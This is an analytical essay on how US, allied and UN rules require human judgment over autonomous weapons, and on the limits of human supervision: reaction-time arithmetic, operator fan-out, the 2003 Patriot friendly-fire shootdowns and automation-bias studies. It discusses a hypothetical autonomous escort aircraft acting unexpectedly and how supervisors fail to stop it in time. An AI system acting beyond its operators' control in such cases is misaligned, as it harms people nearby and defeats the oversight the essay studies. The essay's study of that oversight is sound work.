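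Part of the confusion probably comes from stricter promises about particular weapons. The Air Force has committed that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon from a Collaborative Combat Aircraft. This is a human-in-the-loop rule, but the Air Force imposed it on itself. Directive 3000.09 would not forbid the Air Force from dropping the rule and letting the aircraft choose their targets, but it would normally require senior officials to approve the change.

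### How senior review works

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which for most programmes begins after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design. They are the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review the design and plans to check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon's targeting method accounts for the risk to everything else nearby, and that the test plan suits the harm a mistake could do. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review before the officials give their approval.

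The second approval comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief as one of the approving officials. By then, the programme must have demonstrated that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the actual controls and training, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also needs a system for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. A full legal review must be complete.

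Four groups of weapons skip this process, although they still go through ordinary acquisition and legal reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by engaging materiel, which broadly means equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets;
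- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The escort aircraft avoids senior review under the first exemption because the pilot is supposed to designate every target. The second exemption could also matter because it covers "networked defense" of crewed platforms, which need not carry the defending weapon themselves. If the Air Force gave the escorts a mode for shooting down missiles fired at the pilot's aircraft, with the pilot watching and able to intervene, that mode would be autonomous but might still escape senior review. A mode for attacking enemy fighters would be much harder to fit under this exemption, since a crewed fighter has a person inside and may not be attacking anyone yet.

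A weapon that has passed the review needs another if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures are so substantial that the old approval no longer covers it. A routine software update probably would not require a new review, but one that enabled the weapon to recognise a new class of target probably would. The difference can be hard to see with learned software, because retraining on new data might unintentionally change how the weapon treats familiar targets. The directive's testing requirements apply to such an update even if the review requirement does not.

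In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. This waives only the approvals and the checks that go with them, so the design standard, the testing duties and the law of war still apply. A weapon fielded under a waiver must therefore still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, but the senior officials need not have verified that it does. The U.S. law *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, so a weapon may be in action for a month before Congress is notified.

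### What people must know and when they must decide

Under the American directive, commanders and operators should know how the weapon behaves and what its limits are. Meaningful human control requires more knowledge of the place where the weapon will be used. According to Article 36, the user needs accurate information about the technology, its intended result and the context of the attack. An officer who knew exactly which heat signature a drone would strike, but had no idea how many farm vehicles in the area gave off the same signature, would lack meaningful control. An American officer would also be at fault, but for failing to take the precautions the law of war requires, not because of anything in the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

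The U.S. Senate bill defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability "to exercise informed human agency". This includes the ability to understand the weapon's operational context, with help from training and design. A separate clause requires the weapon to provide enough information about its status and "decision logic" for operators to understand it and control its behaviour. This goes further than the directive, which requires that operators get feedback on the weapon's status but not on why it chose a target.

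The directive leaves the timing of human judgment almost completely open. The United States told the UN expert group in 2018 that human judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. On this view, a commander can exercise all the necessary judgment before launch. Article 36 and its allies reply that the law of war requires a judgment about each attack. If a commander sends a weapon to strike any radar in a small stretch of sea during the next ten minutes, the judgment made before launch can plausibly cover what happens. But if the weapon roams a province for a week, that single decision has to cover many attacks in circumstances nobody has considered.

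The Kelly bill lets a weapon's designer influence how much human responsibility the law requires. Its definition includes the ability "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force", and it calls for mechanisms to do so, which suggests that a person must be able to act during the mission. But the duties to provide supervision, intervention and manual control each apply only "when appropriate given system design", and all the design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The first qualification is close to circular, because a manufacturer could design a drone to work with its radio switched off and then argue that supervision is inappropriate given that design. The drafters presumably wanted to avoid banning useful weapons by accident.

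An opaque weapon might pass any of these tests. The biggest obstacle in the directive is a clause requiring the weapon's technology and data to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A strict reading would exclude a weapon whose target recognition depends on a neural network that even its engineers cannot explain. But the clause requires only "appropriate" technologies of this kind, depending on how much harm a mistake could do, and the relevant personnel need not be the operators. The Pentagon could reasonably accept a network if its engineers can explain how they built, trained and tested it, even if they cannot explain individual outputs. That reading of "explainable" is generous, but a stricter one would rule out much of the AI the Pentagon is trying to buy.

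Meaningful human control has stricter and looser versions. Article 36 wants users to know what will trigger a strike, which may be possible with an opaque network. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account with two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The second is that the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

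Software that tells hostile aircraft from friendly ones only by whether they come from over the sea would fail the first condition, even with a perfect test score, because it responds to the direction of approach rather than to hostility. An opaque weapon could satisfy both conditions, but nobody could be sure it met the first without evidence of what its software had learned.

The Kelly bill requires a weapon to display its "decision logic" only as far as practicable, so a manufacturer could argue that displaying a network's logic is impracticable and offer the operator a confidence score instead. The bill's certification rule is harder to avoid. Before the Pentagon fielded a weapon able to select and attack targets without human supervision, its chief weapons tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would have to certify that the weapon allows ultimate human responsibility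 and has proved secure, safe and reliable in tests. A team playing the enemy would first have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon, and significant software updates would require new tests. The bill does not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

### The changes of 2026

The *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is an order to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires these AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each word:

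- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

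The first two definitions match distinctions that engineers already use. For example, a brittle weapon can be reliable but not robust. Steerability comes closest to addressing how the weapon works internally, but it concerns shaping the weapon's behaviour rather than understanding it.

Controllability is the closest of the four to human judgment, but it is a rather weak substitute. In the escort example, the pilot monitored the aircraft and corrected it, so in one sense the system was controllable. But the definition does not specify when the correction must come, so it would also count as corrective action if the Air Force grounded the fleet after the aircraft had fired. For a weapon, it usually matters most whether someone can act before the missile hits.

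The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", and none of its four definitions requires anybody to understand or predict a system. It holds commanders at every level responsible for keeping AI use within the law. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Council on Foreign Relations points out that this places accountability inside the military chain of command rather than with an outside regulator. Any further protection will depend heavily on the directive that the memorandum requires the Pentagon to rewrite.

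The White House gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue the update. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the haste in a letter to the Pentagon. He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to get a host country to restrict American access to its bases or airspace.

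No new directive appears to have come out by early December. Vincent describes a Pentagon memo of 30 November that sets deadlines for establishing the Autonomous Warfare Command but none for reissuing the directive. The department may have finished a new directive without publishing it. Congress should still learn of any change to the directive, because a law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days.

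The government has also been trying to stop its suppliers from imposing their own limits. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that vendors must allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Suppliers are poorly suited to setting the rules of war, and the Pentagon has a fair case for rejecting a private veto over lawful operations. But without that veto, more depends on the government's own standard.

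Congress has been trying to put that standard into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included human-judgment requirements in its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027. The requirements largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and take substantial parts from Kelly's bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and to design weapons so that people can exercise ultimate responsibility.

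The 2023 directive requires that weapons allow people to exercise judgment, while the committee's text would require the department to make sure that people actually exercise it. A force that fielded a well-designed weapon but gave its operators no time to think could meet the directive's requirement and still breach the committee's.

The committee also tried to explain what "appropriate" involves. Weapons would have to allow supervision, offer a way to intervene or stop an attack, include fail-safes for manual control and give their controllers adequate data. The draft would write the directive's senior review into law, so that a future defense secretary could not abolish it with a new directive. It would also require records and incident reports, and prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. At the same time, it urges the department to "maximize uses"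 of autonomy and AI.

In the House, the Armed Services Committee published a subcommittee draft with a section entitled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems". Negotiators then combined the House and Senate bills, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December.

Whether the Senate's human-judgment requirements are still in the bill is unconfirmed. The committee's announcement does not list the AI provisions that the negotiators kept. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading in the first two titles, on procurement and on research and testing, mentions human judgment in the use of force. This is weak evidence that the negotiators dropped the requirements, because the House draft had put its own section on autonomous systems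 in Title XV. The bill also has yet to become law.

### The Red Cross, the United Nations and other governments

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to adopt new binding rules. These would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack people. They would allow other autonomous weapons under strict limits and effective human supervision.

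The first prohibition concerns a weapon's effects, so it does not automatically exclude a neural network. Users might understand and predict very well what an opaque weapon will hit in a particular place, but explaining its effects is harder. If the weapon struck a bus, it would hardly be sufficient to say that the bus resembled something in the training data. The escort aircraft might have met the Red Cross test on the morning of its flight, but it would struggle to meet it now, because nobody can explain what it did. However, "sufficiently" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate". The real difference is that the Red Cross rule would make a weapon that failed the test unlawful for every state that joined the treaty.

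States have discussed such a treaty since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group has worked on a two-tier draft that would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. Recent versions call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with "control", the term used by critics of the American position. Forty-two states said in September 2025 that they were ready to begin negotiations based on the draft.

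The group's mandate led up to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026. Its result is unconfirmed. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can stop it from opening treaty negotiations. Supporters of a treaty have therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution there to hold further talks, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The General Assembly can recommend a treaty or start negotiations on one, but it cannot oblige any of those three to join.

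Russia has consistently opposed a new treaty. It accepts that people should remain in control of weapons, but argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States has also resisted a binding treaty, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some in Washington argue the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

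China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons is narrower than it sounds. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China divided these weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones and proposed banning the unacceptable kind. A weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, operates without any human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Because a weapon must meet all five conditions, almost any weapon with a working abort command would fall outside the ban. That includes the escort aircraft, which stopped when the pilot ordered it to.

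Britain supports "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand, so the British position is close to the American one. The defence ministry's detailed rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part appeared in November 2024. They make named senior people responsible for AI and require more senior approval for the projects with the greatest ethical risks, in some cases from ministers.

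The British rules build on five ethical principles from 2022, one of which is understanding. The relevant people must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and designers must build in the means for them to do so. But the ministry also accepted that full transparency about how every system works is neither practicable nor desirable. The British rules therefore also allow an opaque weapon, provided its users understand it well enough to do their jobs.

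### Flexibility and vagueness

Supporters of the American standard point to the variety of weapons it has to cover. A missile that appears on a ship's radar 20 kilometres away and flies at 800 metres a second arrives in 25 seconds. If several come at once, a crew that had to approve each shot might lose the ship. A drone hunting for one person in a town has more time and many more chances to kill the wrong person. A rule strict enough to protect the townspeople from the drone would make the ship's guns useless. The word "appropriate" lets officials require different levels of human judgment in each case, and the standard does not need rewriting every time the technology changes.

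This argument is strong against requiring the same degree of control everywhere, but much weaker against setting any minimum. Lawmakers could require a person to approve each target unless the weapon belongs to a listed exception, such as defence against incoming missiles. The directive already uses listed exceptions to determine which weapons need senior review. People would argue about what belongs on the list, but they would do so before the weapon was used, and the question in dispute would be clear.

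The opposing argument is that nobody can say when a commander has broken the standard. If the commander in the escort example allowed the aircraft to attack any fighter-sized contact within 50 kilometres for the next hour, one officer might consider this a sensible use of judgment in advance and another an abdication. The directive would not settle their disagreement. Just Security makes a related complaint that people routinely confuse the directive's terms, but it recommends tightening the definitions and keeping the framework.

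Defenders can reply that law is full of open standards. The law of war forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions, and officers apply both terms every day. No legislator could specify how many civilian deaths would be excessive for every possible target, but people still treat proportionality as a meaningful rule.

The comparison is fair, but words like "excessive" have gained content over time from court judgments, military manuals, investigations and public criticism of particular attacks, so people can compare a new case with older ones. The Pentagon's standard lacks such a record because the directive has produced hardly any public cases. After the 2023 update, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss whether any specific weapon had gone through the review, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*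 (2023) reported. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, but these go to its defence committees, so lawyers, allies and officers elsewhere cannot learn from them.

Secrecy therefore weakens the standard more than the word "appropriate" does. The department could publish summaries of past reviews, with the technical details removed, so that officers could learn which arrangements had passed and which had not. The U.S. Senate bill would help a little by requiring the chief weapons tester to publish testing standards within 18 months. It would also add a reviewer whose job is to find faults in weapons. The current process relies largely on officials who help to set policy and acquire weapons. But the new reviewer needs staff and money, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's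 funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee proposed expanding the office's duties in the same year.

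## Supervising a weapon while it acts

The Senate committee's draft would require that a person be able to supervise a weapon and stop its attack. An abort switch in the cockpit helps only if somebody presses it before the missile launches, which depends on how quickly the weapon acts and whether the person watching it has reason to doubt the display.

### Eleven seconds of work

To stop a machine, a person must notice that it is doing something unexpected, understand what it is doing, decide whether to intervene and send the order. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes a similar sequence for drone operators, who recognise a problem, solve it and communicate the solution while the drone has to wait. An armed aircraft that has begun an attack might not wait, and even a very good supervisor will be too late if the four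 steps take longer than the aircraft needs to fire.

Suppose that in the escort example, the aircraft could fire 12 seconds after it turns. The pilot needs 3 seconds to notice the turn, 5 to understand that the aircraft is preparing a shot, 2 to decide and 1 to transmit the abort order. That takes 11 seconds in total, leaving one second to spare.

No pilot will take exactly 11 seconds every time. If the total time follows a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the pilot will take more than 12 seconds, and so be too late, about 31% of the time. If a badly placed warning added two seconds to the average, that share would rise to about 69%.

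If both aircraft turn at once towards different contacts, the pilot may notice both turns within the first 3 seconds but can think through only one problem at a time. The first abort order arrives after 11 seconds, as before. The pilot then needs another 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 seconds for the other aircraft, so the second order arrives after 19 seconds, 7 seconds too late. If the pilot is too absorbed in the first problem to notice the other turn until the first order has arrived, the second order arrives after 22 seconds.

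A pilot can save time by ordering both aircraft to hold fire as soon as anything looks wrong, without first trying to understand why. This takes only 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 seconds. It is sensible on a test range, where an unnecessary abort wastes a sortie at worst. In combat, however, one of the aircraft may be turning towards a real attacker, and a pilot who stops it by reflex loses its protection when it is needed.

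The consequences of a pilot's slow response also depend on what the weapon does without one. A slow pilot loses a chance to fire if the weapon needs consent, but lets a mistaken shot go ahead if the weapon fires unless the pilot objects. The pilot in the escort example was relying on a consent rule, but could not tell from the cockpit whether the aircraft was still following it.

### How many machines one person can watch

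Air forces want one person to direct several aircraft, since a separate pilot for each would remove much of the benefit. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out. The idea goes back to Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, later described how to measure it. The usual estimate is:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

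Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to an acceptable state. Together they determine the fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. While one drone flies alone for 60 seconds, the operator has just enough time to give each of the other four 15 seconds of attention.

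This schedule leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, each drone needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75. An operator who stays below 70% can work for about 52 of every 75 seconds, which is enough for three drones rather than five.

The formula also assumes that the operator attends to each machine as soon as it needs help. In practice, a machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or has lost track of events and does not realise that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time. If the drones in the example wait 15 seconds on average, the estimate falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3.

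They tested the correction in a simulation where each operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, while the operator replanned when something unexpected happened and gave the commands to arm and fire. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. The estimate fell by 36% even with a highly automated system that needed operators only for exceptions. Automation had removed most of the queue of tasks waiting for them, but they still had to notice the exceptions.

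*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) identifies another source of error, which is that neglect time combines how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The paper's own model predicts that people can handle fewer robots as the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's real ability grows.

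By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the largest team a person can manage is never smaller than the fan-out estimate and is sometimes larger. But this result comes from mathematics and from simulated robots surveying an area, where a waiting robot does little harm.

Fan-out is a poor safety measure for weapons because it relies on averages. Suppose each escort aircraft behaves as expected for an average of an hour, then needs 11 seconds of the pilot's attention. The formula gives 3,600 ÷ 11 + 1, or about 328 aircraft that one pilot could supervise. Yet the pilot could not stop even two that acted at the same moment. An air force needs to know how many aircraft might need stopping within the same few seconds, and aircraft that run the same software and detect the same contact are quite likely to make the same mistake at the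 same time.

Pilots may not allow for this. Air Force researchers put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator, where each watched four uncrewed aircraft for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that an unreliable aircraft increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three. The researchers took this as a sign of discernment, which it would be if each aircraft failed for its own reasons. But when one escort breaks formation because of a software fault, the pilot should trust the other escort less, since it probably has the same fault. Thirteen pilots are also too few to rule out a moderate loss of trust, and Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, has called for replication.

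### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews supervising Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot can carry out most of an engagement by itself. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for one of these weapons coming directly towards them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically and got no reply. They had about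 a minute to decide, and they fired. The Patriot missile killed both men aboard the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found problems with nearly everything the Patriot crew had relied on. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could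 not see the wider picture of the airspace.

A minute is five times as long as the pilot has in the escort example. The crew noticed the track, knew what the symbol meant and had time to decide. But they had no reason to doubt the symbol, because the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

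Commanders then tried to add a human check by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that a system in automatic mode could not fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the army for more than 35 years, describes how this went wrong. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot, Nathan White.

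Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The order was supposed to give people a second look, but it caused the system to fire. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign, of which nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The sample is small, and the risk to each friendly aircraft that flew past a battery must have been far lower than 18%. But the figure is appalling for a commander deciding how far to trust the next recommendation to fire.

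The official inquiries disagreed less about the facts than about the causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew who hit the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and that its investigators found no negligence. The British board counted those rules among the causes, because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The US Army's board criticised training that consisted of rote drills. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wanted operators to have more control over engagements and to practise on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

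The misclassification should not have been a surprise, because Patriot had made such errors in a series of operational tests. The crews' training and procedures did not take account of these errors. Hawley traces the accidents to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had also encouraged the army to trust it. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Greater alertness alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because an alert crew that still trusted the wrong symbol would have fired sooner.

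The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the Iranian airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a military code. The captain relied on their reports and decided to fire a little under four minutes after first seeing the aircraft as a possible threat. Training people to distrust their displays might have saved the Tornado, but it could have made matters worse on the *Vincennes*, where the display was largely right.

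These errors still happen. In December 2024 an American warship mistook a US Navy Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely (New Lines Magazine, *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*).

### Who defers to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that people may favour the system's output even when other information contradicts it. Accepting good advice is not bias, so researchers have to distinguish excessive reliance from sensible reliance.

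*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment in a military setting, recruited about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged whether ten aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, after they answered, they got a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was correct and whether its source had had "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

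Participants changed their answers 23% of the time overall. When the advice came from AI, participants with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that people learn its limits as they come to know more. Confidence in their own ability mattered as well. After AI advice, people who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

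The differences are modest, and a switch could be a mistake or a correction. The high end of the scale also contains few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both AI knowledge questions. Nobody in the study had trained for the task or feared that a missile was coming. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, but a Patriot crew drilled for months to trust one system surely differs from the public.

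Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI. That fits the survey, but by 2003 the US Army had been using Patriot for nearly twenty years and had come to trust it more. Hawley notes that the army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. Its training taught them to trust the system too. Experience probably helps only if it includes the machine's failures and is passed on to the people at the controls.

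In one of two recent studies of military aviators, the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory found that pilots who used automation more performed better, with each 10% increase in use adding about one point to their task score. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. They complied with it more when their workload was higher, which is worrying because a pilot directing escorts in a fight will be most inclined to go along with the software when there is least time to check it.

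The other study is relevant to what the pilot's display should show. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 army aviators do several tasks at once on a computer while software took over some of the tasks as the aviators' workload changed. Each aviator did four sessions, two with a display that showed what the automation was doing and why, and two without that information. The researchers also varied whether the aviators chose to hand over a task or the software took it over without their approval.

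The explanations increased the aviators' workload but not their trust, and the aviators understood the situation better without them. Letting people choose when to hand a task to the automation had clearer benefits. Their reliance on it became better calibrated, and they wasted less attention on tasks it was already doing. Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving the explanations out by default and offering them when a pilot asks or during particular phases of a flight.

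This weakens the case for the Kelly bill's proposal that weapons give operators information about their "decision logic". The experiment did not involve weapons, and a pilot whose escort has just turned towards a possible airliner may need an explanation more than someone doing computer tasks. Still, each extra line on the display takes time to read, and that pilot has only one second to spare.

### Trust that matches the machine

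Trust is calibrated when a person relies on a machine as much as its reliability in the current conditions justifies. An example shows why this is better than habitual trust or suspicion. Suppose a pilot working alone misidentifies 10% of contacts, while the aircraft's software misidentifies 2% over the open sea and 20% near a civilian airport. Half the contacts appear in each place.

A pilot who always accepts the software's identification is wrong 11% of the time, and one who always ignores it is wrong 10% of the time. If the pilot relies on the software at sea and on personal judgment near the airport, the error rate falls to 6%. A commander who gave the pilot only the software's average error rate would make the software seem slightly worse than the pilot's own judgment, when it is very useful at sea and dangerous near the airport.

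Supervisors who trust a weapon too much can let a mistaken shot through, as happened with the Tornado, but too little trust can also kill people. A suspicious pilot may abort a justified defence, or spend so long checking one aircraft that an enemy gets through elsewhere. An air force that switched off its missile defences after every false alarm would leave its bases exposed.

If stated trust does not predict use, as in the army study, questionnaires are a poor way to find out whether a pilot's trust is calibrated. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, therefore looked for ways to measure trust in the cockpit as part of its Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed software for dogfights. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) describes one method. The software flies the dogfight while the pilot works on a separate task as a mission commander, and a helmet-mounted tracker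 records where the pilot looks. A pilot who does not trust the software keeps looking up from the task to check the fight.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, measured pilots' trust in autonomy during real flight. Nine pilots took part in an experiment with nine combat scenarios, managing a mission while an autonomous agent controlled their own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it and their mental workload, then compared these measures with conventional trust ratings. They could measure trust in real time but could not yet classify it as appropriate, excessive or insufficient, because that would also require knowing how trustworthy the software was at each moment.

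Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, went on to test a system meant to help pilots divide their attention. The DARPA programme partly funded the work. With the system running, pilots did better at their other tasks, had a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more. The first two results are encouraging, but the extra trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before.

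Another approach, which Taylor proposes in slides on trust in dogfight software, is to display the software's current confidence and its recent trend. Taylor cites earlier research in which such displays calibrated trust better than a single overall reliability figure. This could help in the example of the sea and the airport if the software's confidence falls near the airport. But learned software can report high confidence about a contact unlike anything in its training, and displaying that confidence would then make the pilot's trust less well calibrated.

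DARPA's programme also put AI in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16, in real dogfights. Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI but never had to, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is good evidence that the software flew safely in those fights, but hardly any evidence about supervision, because it doesn't show whether the pilots would have spotted a dangerous manoeuvre in time.

### What the mission commander can add

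A commander on the ground usually knows more than the pilot about what else is in the sky. Flight plans may show that the contact is an airliner, or another base may have reported the same strange turn that morning. But the commander cannot use this knowledge quickly, because the pilot must first describe the problem and then wait for a reply. If each of them needs 4 seconds to speak, the total in the escort example rises from 11 seconds to 19, and the aircraft could have fired 7 seconds before that.

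The commander's data may also be older and less detailed. If the link delays the picture by 3 seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second is 750 metres from where the commander sees it. The commander may see a symbol change direction without seeing how sharply the aircraft turned or what the pilot was doing.

The Patriot cases show both the value and the danger of a more distant view. The British board thought that access to the wider air picture would have made the first crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. In the second shootdown, the tactical director was already at battalion headquarters but misunderstood how the subordinate batteries would respond to an order. A distant commander does not need to know a machine's exact position, but does need to know its mode before giving it an order.

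A second person is also a weak check if both people rely on the same information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and the platoon wounded two other Rangers. A commander who hears the same reports or sees the same sensor feed as the pilot will often reach the same wrong conclusion.

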